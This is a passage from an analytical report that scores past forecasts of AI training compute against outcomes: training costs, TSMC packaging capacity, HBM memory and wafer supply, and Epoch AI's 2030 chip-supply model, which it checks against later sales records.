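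Lohn and Musser's chip count was much too high. As they acknowledged, data-center chips cost far more than gaming chips, so 37 percent of revenue meant a much smaller share of units. Epoch AI later counted about 16 million H100e of AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. The fleet Lohn and Musser assumed would have had more than twice the training speed of all those chips running at 40 percent utilization.

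The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, since a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the date by less than a year. It would matter more in a forecast that used the actual growth in compute of 4.5 times a year, where the same error would move the date by 18 months.

Lohn and Musser also discussed a third limit, the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, and each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG needed 280. Passing results between processors caused congestion, which Lohn and Musser called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further. Megatron-Turing's developers had used 4,480 GPUs in 2021, and less than three years later Meta used about 16,000 faster ones for Llama 3.1 405B.

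### What Lohn and Musser got right and what they missed

These forecasts were right that the trend could not last. The trend line they used reaches about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2025, roughly 3,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

The report was much less useful for predicting what would replace the trend. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing and the trend to slow rather than end abruptly, but they gave no new rate. They tested only growth of more than tenfold a year. Their argument leaves fourfold growth possible for many more years, as the last column of the table shows. Yet they advised governments that future progress would depend far more on talent and efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

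Some of Lohn and Musser's own numbers conflicted with their forecast. They imagined a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and cost about $200 million. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products. OpenAI released GPT-4 14 months later, and it used about half as much compute as they had calculated.

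They also estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and cost over $2 billion. They called this a very high price, though within reach of a nation-state, and the GPUs would be only 0.2 percent of a year's supply by their count. Neither chips nor money ruled out such a run in their calculations, but they didn't expect a company to pay for it. Three and a half years later, a private company, xAI, trained Grok 4 with slightly more compute.

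### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on AI and other large-scale risks and 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams and had to explain their reasoning to each other.

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, but not its size in FLOP. For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million, with a 90 percent range of $10 million to $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. That median covers every kind of expert who answered, because only five or six specialized in AI, too few for a separate median to be very informative. The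 experts' forecasts started higher than the superforecasters' and fell during the discussions.

These forecasts soon proved too low. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million, well above what the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Most expensive AI training run by year* resolved at $178 million for its first date. Against that figure, the superforecasters' error ratio is 0.2 and the experts' is 0.34. These ratios are rough because the tournament and the Metaculus question may differ in their dates and their rules for counting costs.

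The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. It gives no score for training costs, but the participants made the same kind of error on other AI questions. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts in the field gave them 24.6 percent.

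A separate question on the price of computing allows a rough conversion into FLOP. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, $35 million would buy 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what Google had used for Gemini Ultra a year before the deadline. Hadshar found that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range. On one team, five of eight members had relied on outdated price data.

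According to their written explanations, several teams reached these low spending figures by multiplying current costs by a modest factor. One team argued that costs had stayed at about $10 million for years, with AlphaZero, from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, in the same range. Another pointed out that OpenAI's 2018 trend would have required a training run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Tech companies were also cutting budgets in 2022.

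DeepMind had just shown, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Some forecasters also concluded from this result that text would run short and that models, and therefore training compute, would stay small for a while. But a developer can use just as much compute by training a smaller model on much more text.

Forecasters who expected higher spending pointed to rich companies in strong competition, and to the money that better AI would earn. Events supported them.

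Extending the published trends would have done better. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, spending would have to grow 3.7-fold a year to sustain the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute that Sevilla and colleagues had found for all models, or 1.9-fold a year to sustain their 2.3-fold rate. Starting from $10 million for PaLM in April 2022, spending would reach about $340 million by the end of 2024 at the faster rate and $60 million at the slower one. The Metaculus figure falls between the two, while $35 million is below both. Across the questions it scored, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and that the group medians showed no sign of beating it.

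### Willingness to spend and actual training costs

The forecasts disagreed most about how much a company would pay for one training run. Cotra assumed that if AI kept improving, the largest companies would be willing to spend what they could afford. The superforecasters started from what companies had recently paid. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years and that the most expensive run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. Training Grok 4 cost more than twice that in 2025, assuming H100s rent for $2 an hour.

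The largest training run cost about $4.6 million in 2020 (GPT-3), about $60 million in 2023 and about $700 million in 2025. These estimates use different accounting methods, and the last depends on the assumed rental price, but they imply that costs grew about 2.7 times a year, or 2.9 times if the 2025 rental price was $3 an hour. Training compute grew 4.2 times a year between the 2020 and 2025 models. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about two-thirds of that growth, and cheaper computation for the rest.

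That growth is well below what the 2018 trend required and far above the superforecasters' 9 percent a year. It is also slower than the fourfold annual growth that Cotra assumed up to 2025. She still came close to the right total, partly because she started from a lower cost in 2020, about $1 million for a run of AlphaStar's size.

A limit on spending still exists, but the sums are much larger than most forecasters of 2022 imagined. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI thinks this spending could be justified if AI can automate a significant share of work, and notes that AI companies' revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it kept growing threefold a year. The forecasters of 2022 had almost no such revenue on which to base their estimates.

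## Forecasts of packaging, memory and wafer supply, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, companies wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. Production became a tighter limit than money, so forecasters began to study factories more closely. Many predicted the capacity for one component, most often CoWoS packaging, in wafers per month. Forecasters must convert that figure into a number of chips before they can use it to estimate training compute.

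### From packaging wafers to chips

Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, makes a good example. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. Each die is close to 858 mm², the largest area that chipmaking machines can print in one exposure. If a die measures 800 mm² and a memory stack 11 by 11 millimeters, the size that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes, the parts cover

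2 × 800 + 8 × 121 ≈ 2,570 mm²

TSMC mounts the processor and memory chips on an interposer, a thin wiring layer that has to be slightly larger than the chips' combined area. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives the largest CoWoS interposer of the time as 2,831 mm² and lists the B200 among the chips that use it. A square of that area has sides of about 53 mm. Sixteen such squares fit on a round 300 mm wafer, in a four-by-five grid without the corners.

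Some packages fail. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99 percent for the older version of CoWoS and somewhat less for CoWoS-L, the version in the B200. At a yield of 90 percent, a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month gives

10,000 × 12 × 16 × 0.90 ≈ 1.7 million B200s a year

A failed package also ruins the dies and memory inside it, so TSMC needs parts for 1.9 million chips, or about 3.8 million logic dies and 15 million memory stacks. Roughly 60 dies of this size fit on a logic wafer. If 65 percent of them work, TSMC has to make about 98,000 logic wafers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers worldwide, so 10,000 packaging wafers a month use less than 3 percent of that supply.

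Fewer chips fit on a packaging wafer as chips get larger. An H100 has one die of 814 mm² and six memory positions, and by the same method about 29 of them fit on a wafer. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, warned in *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) that larger chips would keep packaging in short supply even as TSMC expanded capacity. But by Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so a wafer of B200s provides about 36 H100e of computing power. The switch to the B200 therefore cut the number of chips per wafer by almost half but raised the computing power per wafer by a quarter.

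### Packaging forecasts and what TSMC built

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, identified CoWoS as the bottleneck for AI chips. Weak sales of phones and computers had left spare capacity in most of the supply chain, but AI chips already took most of the CoWoS and HBM supply, and by spring 2023 they had used up the spare capacity in both.

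TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so analysts estimate it from talks with its suppliers and customers. In 2023 they disagreed even on the current level. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* cited the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes for a capacity of 8,000 wafers a month and a plan to reach about 20,000 by the end of 2024. A second DigiTimes report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, put the planned capacity for the same date at 14,500 to 16,600. In August JPMorgan's analysts expected 28,000 to 30,000, according to TrendForce (2023).

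The best-known missed forecast, from the same month, put CoWoS capacity at 15,000 wafers a month in August 2023 and 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025. The forecaster saw little chance of a serious packaging shortage after 2024. Bajarin (2026), writing for the technology consultancy Creative Strategies, describes the forecast without naming its author in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*. By January 2025, another forecaster expected TSMC to pass 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year.

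Bajarin puts the gap at a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, but he is comparing one forecast with another, and he notes that only an outcome can prove a forecast wrong. The year-end figures that Epoch AI collected from analysts allow a better test. They are 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month for 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. The table uses the midpoint of each range. It also includes a target of 35,000 from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*, TrendForce's May 2024 figure of almost 40,000, and a figure of 80,000 that TechPowerUp repeated from supply-chain sources in October 2024.

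| Forecast made | Date forecast | Wafers a month | Reached | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, lower press report | End of 2024 | 14,500–16,600 | 37,500 | 0.41 |
| 2023, higher press report | End of 2024 | 20,000 | 37,500 | 0.53 |
| August 2023, JPMorgan | End of 2024 | 28,000–30,000 | 37,500 | 0.77 |
| Late 2023 | 2024 | 35,000 | 37,500 | 0.93 |
| May 2024 | End of 2024 | 40,000 | 37,500 | 1.07 |
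| August 2023, unnamed forecaster | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 54,000 (year's average) | 0.51 |
| October 2024 | 2025 | 80,000 | 70,000 (year end) | 1.14 |
| January 2025 | End of 2025 | more than 80,000 | 70,000 | at least 1.14 |

The August 2023 forecast for 2025 was therefore about half the outcome, and the forecast that replaced it was somewhat too high. The outcomes are also analysts' estimates, but they can be checked separately against chip sales. By Epoch AI's count, the chips that the four largest American designers produced in 2025 needed about 47,000 packaging wafers a month on average, so TSMC could not have made them with 30,000.

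The unnamed forecaster got the starting level about right but underestimated growth. Capacity would have to grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year to go from 15,000 wafers a month to the middle of the 2025 range. It actually grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. DIGITIMES, the research arm of the trade paper, was still cautious in August 2024, forecasting growth of more than 50 percent a year from 2023 to 2028. At exactly 50 percent a year, TSMC would reach about 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, but analysts expect it to have 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026.

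TSMC underestimated how much its capacity would grow but predicted well when the shortage would ease. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2023 that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 and that the shortage would ease toward the end of that year, according to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2023). Capacity rose by a factor of about 2.6. By September 2023 TSMC expected the shortage of AI chips to last another year and a half, until about March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of all CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and 83 to 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

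The unnamed forecaster was nearly right that the packaging shortage would ease after 2024, but easing it took twice the expected capacity. The forecast had underestimated demand at least as badly as supply, and a chip count based on it would have been off by half. The shortage also eased only partly. In mid-2025, stocks of the older CoWoS version built up while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's new chips needed, remained in short supply.

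### Memory forecasts

Memory companies rarely report HBM sales separately, so there are fewer clear forecasts to score. Micron, the smallest of the three HBM makers, made one of the boldest in mid-2023, when its chief business officer said its next generation of HBM would reach volume production early in 2024 and bring in substantially more revenue in 2025. He also aimed for a larger share of HBM than Micron had of ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues found this hard to believe, because Micron was still struggling to make the best grade of a generation that SK Hynix had mass-produced since 2020.

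Micron was right about revenue. Its HBM sales passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and reached nearly $2 billion two quarters later, roughly a fifth of the world market. But the technical doubts had some basis. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) again placed Micron behind SK Hynix and Samsung, this time on HBM4, the newest generation.

The whole HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates rise about 2.4 times a year, from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. Some of this growth reflects more expensive types of memory, so the number of gigabytes grew more slowly.

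Forecasts of total memory sales were too low. A forecast from late 2023 put 2024 sales at about $130 billion, but they reached $165 billion, an error ratio of 0.79. A model from 2024 predicted that sales of the two main kinds of memory would be $206 billion in 2025 and $214 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Bajarin now estimates $230 billion to $240 billion for 2025 and $550 billion to $570 billion for 2026. The forecasters had treated memory as a cyclical business that would recover and level off.

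These revenue forecasts reflect prices more than the supply of AI chips. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio approaches four with HBM4. When manufacturers make more HBM, they have less capacity for other memory, and all memory becomes more expensive. A supply-chain model needs the number of gigabytes, which the forecasts do not include.

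Forecasters saw early that HBM could become a bottleneck. Patel and colleagues described its supply as limited in July 2023, and TrendForce named it alongside packaging in May 2024. It was harder to anticipate how much memory each chip would need. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, a B200 has 192 and its successor, the B300, has 288, so a million B300s use as much memory as 3.6 million H100s.

### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

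Epoch AI's component estimates show the change quarter by quarter. Epoch starts with the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, then works out the wafers, packaging and memory used to make them. This calculation is similar to the B200 example in reverse. Epoch then divides each amount by the world supply of that component. It also counts unfinished or unsold chips, because these had already used up parts.

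For 2025, Epoch AI first estimated that the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A later, more detailed version puts the shares at 87 percent for CoWoS, about 90 percent for HBM and about 10 percent for logic. The two versions date the use of components differently, but the differences do not affect the conclusion that packaging and memory limited production.

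In 2024 the four used roughly two-thirds of HBM. Their share jumped to about 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025, just before packaging began to ease, and reached 97 percent in the fourth. Part of the jump came from American export controls on HBM, which took effect in December 2024. Chinese companies stocked up beforehand, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks that December. Much of the supply that had gone to China then became available to American designers, but memory still became scarcer because the B300 and Google's TPU v7 needed so much of it. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025.

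The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones. The HBM estimate for the last quarter of 2025, for example, depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia had in stock. A share below 100 percent does not prove that capacity was idle, because Epoch AI does not track chips from designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS packaging wafers in 2024 is close to JPMorgan's estimate of 192,000.

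AI chips shared logic factories with chips for phones, computers and networking equipment. These factories were busy, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding the other customers. They could not do this for packaging or HBM, where nearly all the customers were already AI companies.

### The wafer shortage of 2026

In mid-2023 TSMC had spare wafer capacity. Patel and colleagues reported that its 5-nanometer lines, the process generation used for the H100, were less than 70 percent full. Nvidia ordered dies early, and TSMC stored them until it could package them. Less than three years later, wafers were scarce. Epoch AI in 2024 and AI 2027 in April 2025 had both predicted that other parts of the supply chain would become bottlenecks before wafers did.

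Wei described the change to investors in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026). He had asked cloud companies whether a lack of electricity would delay their data centers. They replied that they had started planning for power five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC.

The shortage was worst at 3 nanometers, the generation after 5. In March Chiam and colleagues projected that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Both figures include processors and networking chips for AI servers as well as AI chips.

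The jump from 12 percent to almost 60 is plausible because the two percentages refer to different groups of wafers. Epoch AI's 12 percent is a share of all 3- and 5-nanometer wafers. In 2025 most AI chips, including the B200, still came from the 5-nanometer family. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to 3 nanometers, which had made up only 37 percent of the combined supply the year before. Phone and computer chips were using the same lines and had not yet moved to 2 nanometers in large numbers. The next AI chips therefore had to come from a much smaller pool of wafers, and a forecaster who saw AI using a tenth of advanced wafers could easily conclude, wrongly, that production had room to grow tenfold.

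AI companies could still take wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that 5 percent of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would make about 100,000 more Rubin chips, and 25 percent would make about 700,000 more. Phone makers were likely to need fewer wafers because rising memory prices were making phones more expensive. But each extra Rubin chip would also need packaging and HBM.

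Analysts disagreed about whether packaging still limited supply. Chiam and colleagues thought the constraint was easing, because TSMC saw no point in having more packaging capacity than its 3-nanometer wafers could fill. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described a severe shortage and forecast that it would ease only slightly by 2027, even though TSMC planned to raise CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent by then. In July, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth."

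Wei's statement is the most direct evidence, and it shows that packaging still mattered. But wafers and packaging can both be scarce if TSMC expands them together, and different companies can face different shortages. According to TrendForce, Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google secured some components late and ran short. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 as well. By then a model with a single binding constraint for the whole industry was too simple.

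### Why plans are a poor ceiling

Many of the low packaging forecasts treated TSMC's expansion plans as physical limits. Between 2023 and May 2024, the reported plan for the end of 2024 rose from about 15,000 wafers a month to almost 40,000 as TSMC responded to orders. Patel and colleagues quote Wei as saying in 2023 that a customer had phoned within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS, and that TSMC was still evaluating the request. A forecast based on TSMC's plan that week would have left out the capacity TSMC added later.

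There was already evidence that TSMC could add a lot of capacity. In June 2023 it opened a packaging plant with more floor space than all its other packaging plants combined. The plant had room for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, although CoWoS had to share it with two other packaging technologies. TSMC still had to install most of the machines, but it did not have to wait for a building. The floor space would have been a better guide to the upper limit on capacity than the plan was.

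TSMC also has reason to plan for less than its customers request. Wei said in July 2026 that he believed each customer's account of its needs, but that the sum of all those truths was "not a truth." TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate and checks the progress of data centers so that its chips do not end up in storage. If the customers turn out to be right, it has to raise its plans. TSMC raised its 2026 budget for new plants and equipment from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July.

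Plans can also be too high, as the forecasts of 80,000 wafers a month for 2025 showed. A plan is best read as a central estimate for the next year, with a range that extends further above it than below while a shortage lasts.

### Why the binding constraint moves

The second error was to assume that the scarcest component would stay the scarcest. A shortage attracts investment, as it did when TSMC expanded CoWoS. Chip design also changed which component was scarcest. Memory ran short largely because new chips carried much more of it, and 3-nanometer wafers ran short because many designers moved to them in the same year.

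Forecasters get some warning of design changes. Most chip designs are final one to three years before production, according to TrendForce, and companies announce the main features in advance. A forecaster who recalculated the needs of each new chip, as in the B200 example, could have predicted both shortages. If they had kept using the H100's requirements, they would have overestimated how many chips could be made with the available memory and missed the surge in demand for 3-nanometer wafers.

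### Where factories do set the limit

Supply-chain modelers can rightly point out in their defense that some capacity takes years to add. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a wafer factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of technology once it reaches the planned level. It made an exception for 3 nanometers, but the first of the new factories, in Tainan, will not start volume production until the first half of 2027, and one in Japan will follow in 2028.

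Extra money can speed up new wafer capacity only a little. In October 2026, TSMC moved the start of 3-nanometer production in Arizona from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter, according to 张's account of that month's earnings call, *台积电法说会*. It also announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, planned for the first half of 2028. Neither step adds any wafers in 2026.

To raise output sooner, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work and moving some production steps to other factories with spare room. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push output above the lines' official capacity in the second half of 2026. They still concluded that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free area where the machines stand.

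The packaging forecasts failed because TSMC already had an almost empty packaging plant to fill in 2023. A forecast of 3-nanometer wafers for 2027 may do better, because in 2026 TSMC had to finish the buildings before it could add wafer capacity. A modeler can treat wafer capacity as nearly fixed for about two years, whereas packaging forecasts were reliable only about a year ahead.

Even then, the number of AI chips can grow while the number of wafers stays fixed. If AI's share of 3-nanometer output rises from just under 60 percent to 86 percent, AI gets more than 1.4 times as many wafers without any new factories. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only 16 percent, so further growth would have to come from new 3-nanometer factories or from the 2-nanometer generation, where TSMC expects to more than double its annual capacity in 2027. Customers were still raising their orders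 in October 2026, and Wei could not predict whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

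## Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of how many chips could be made by 2030

The packaging forecasts of 2023 proved wrong within two years. In August 2024, Epoch AI looked six years ahead in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether training compute could physically keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Its chip section models the whole supply chain, from wafers to the largest training run one developer could carry out.

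### From wafers to a training run

Epoch AI first estimated that AI chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. TSMC's recent expansions of CoWoS packaging capacity had fallen within that range, and the company planned to expand it by 60 percent a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow 60 percent a year, while one analyst firm expected output to grow 45 percent. TSMC also forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50 percent a year. Epoch AI took this to mean about 35 percent more chips a year, because part of the extra spending would go toward higher prices.

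The supply of logic wafers limits this growth. Epoch AI estimated that factories were making between 100,000 and 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that output would rise 5 to 20 percent a year, for a total of 10 million to 37 million wafers by 2030. It assigned 20 percent of these, or 2 million to 7.4 million wafers, to AI chips.

This wafer limit is high, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 71,000 wafers. If annual wafer use doubled every year through 2029, the total from 2024 on would be 4.5 million wafers, and at 30 percent growth it would be 0.9 million. Chips from other companies would add to these totals, but Epoch AI found that the wafer limit had little effect on its result.

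Epoch AI also assumed that new chips would get 44 percent faster each year, and it added each year's production to the existing stock. On these assumptions, all the AI chips in the world could together perform between 2 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP in a year by 2030.

To estimate how much of this supply one developer could use, Epoch AI estimated how many chips the largest companies held at the start of 2024. It thought Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e out of a world total of 1.5 million to 3.5 million. Its best guess was that Google held a third of the total.

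Some of a developer's chips have to serve customers. Epoch AI assumed that running a model for its users takes about as much compute as training it did. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that used one unit of compute to train last year's model now needs one unit to serve it and four to train the next. Training therefore gets 80 percent of the total. A developer with a third of the world's chips could then use 26 percent of the world's chips for one training run, with a range of 16 to 40 percent.

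Finally, Epoch AI assumed that the run would last two to nine months. The table lists the steps. Its middle values for wafers, world compute and run length are geometric means, and the others are Epoch AI's own.

| Step | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers made by 2030 | 10–37 million | 19 million |
| Share of wafers used for AI chips | – | 20% |
| Compute of the world's AI chips in a year | 2 × 10³⁰ – 4 × 10³¹ FLOP | 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
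| Fraction available for one run | 16–40% | 26% |
| Length of the run | 2–9 months | 4.2 months |
| Largest run that chips allow | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The middle values nearly reproduce the result:

9 × 10³⁰ × 0.26 × (4.2 ÷ 12) ≈ 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI's median of 9 × 10²⁹ comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each input. It corresponds to about 100 million H100e working on a single run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The range is an 80 percent interval, so Epoch AI gave a one in ten chance that the true limit was below it and the same chance that the limit was above it.

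The developer's share is less certain than it appears in the table. In its main text, Epoch AI puts one company's share of chips at 10 to 40 percent, including any set aside for customers. A share of 20 percent, near the middle of that range, would reduce the largest run to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Using supply to test the trend

Epoch AI predicted the size of the largest training run by extrapolating a trend. Six years of growth from Llama 3.1 405B, at 4.1 times a year, leads to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI then used the supply model to check whether manufacturers could make enough chips for a run of that size.

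At 8-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, 16 million H100e would need six months to perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If one developer can get about 20 percent of the world's chips, that run would require close to 100 million H100e worldwide. The median in the supply model is also 100 million H100e, but it refers to the chips in a single run. If those chips are 26 percent of the total, there would be nearly 400 million H100e worldwide. By Epoch AI's median estimate, chip production would allow a run 4.5 times as large as the trend required.

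*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides a partial check because it projects the size of the largest computing clusters without using factory output. If past growth continues, the leading cluster of 2030 will have two million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI expected chips to become about eight times as fast by 2030, so two million of them would equal 16 million H100e, which is what a six-month run needs to stay on trend. Epoch AI also estimated that the hardware would cost about $200 billion, assuming a three-month run on 30 million H100e.

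### The lowest of four limits

A developer also needs electricity, training data and enough time. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Range (FLOP) | Middle value (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median, and the others are geometric means of the ranges.

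Epoch AI estimated that the Llama 3.1 cluster needed 27 megawatts of power. The run projected for 2030 would use about 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer runs by three, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI projected that American data centers would have 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60. If one run could use 26 percent of the remaining 30, it would have about 8 gigawatts, spread over several sites, which is only a little more than the trend requires.

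The data limit comes from the supply of text, images and video. Epoch AI estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, and

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Images and video could raise this about tenfold. The range is very wide because nobody knows how many words a second of video is worth in training. Epoch AI left out AI-written text, which might remove the limit.

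Latency is the delay while chips pass results to one another. A training run consists of many updates to the model, one after another, and each update takes a minimum time no matter how many chips the developer has. Processing more text in each update helps only up to a point. Latency therefore limits the size of a training run, but this limit was far above the others.

A training run needs all four inputs, so the lowest of the four limits determines how large it can be. Epoch AI estimated that the largest feasible run would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. This is lower than its estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP for chips alone, because it expected power to run short first and chips second.

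Epoch AI called training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely to be feasible by 2030, and in one place very likely. Its estimate of the run sizes that power supply would allow suggests odds closer to even, because 2 × 10²⁹ is in the middle of that range. The estimate was cautious, though, because it counted only the growth in power supply that utilities and analysts were already forecasting. Epoch AI noted that developers could pay for new gas or solar plants if they planned three to five years ahead. Epoch AI had ranked power as the tightest limit and chips as the second, but by January 2026 TSMC's cloud customers were short of chips rather than power.

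### A record of the chips sold

Testing the chip estimate requires knowing how many chips the industry has made, but most chip companies do not publish that figure. Epoch AI released its own record in January 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The record covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022 and other large designers from 2024.

Epoch AI's methodology bases most of the estimates on financial data. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products each quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip types using executives' comments to investors, then divides each chip type's revenue by its estimated price. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue. It estimates the price per chip from the cost of the dies, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies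 mainly on the company's statement in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

Company disclosures provide a few checks on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that up to October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is 8 percent too high and 15 percent too low. Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was much less accurate, at 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, or 1.8 times the figure Amazon later published.

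The match with Nvidia's Hopper total also comes partly from adjusted assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a pricing error pushed the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed.

Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for a single chip type in a single quarter mostly span a factor of two. The growth rate is more reliable than any of these estimates because errors that stay constant over time cancel out.

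Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that Google had a third of the world's chips was probably too high, and so was the 26 percent available for one run, which depended on it. Epoch AI had assumed that Google received 1 million to 3.5 million fifth-generation TPUs by the end of 2023, and that 10 to 90 percent of them were the faster version. Its sales table lists only about 0.8 million, of which 2 percent were the faster version.

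### Chip numbers and computing power

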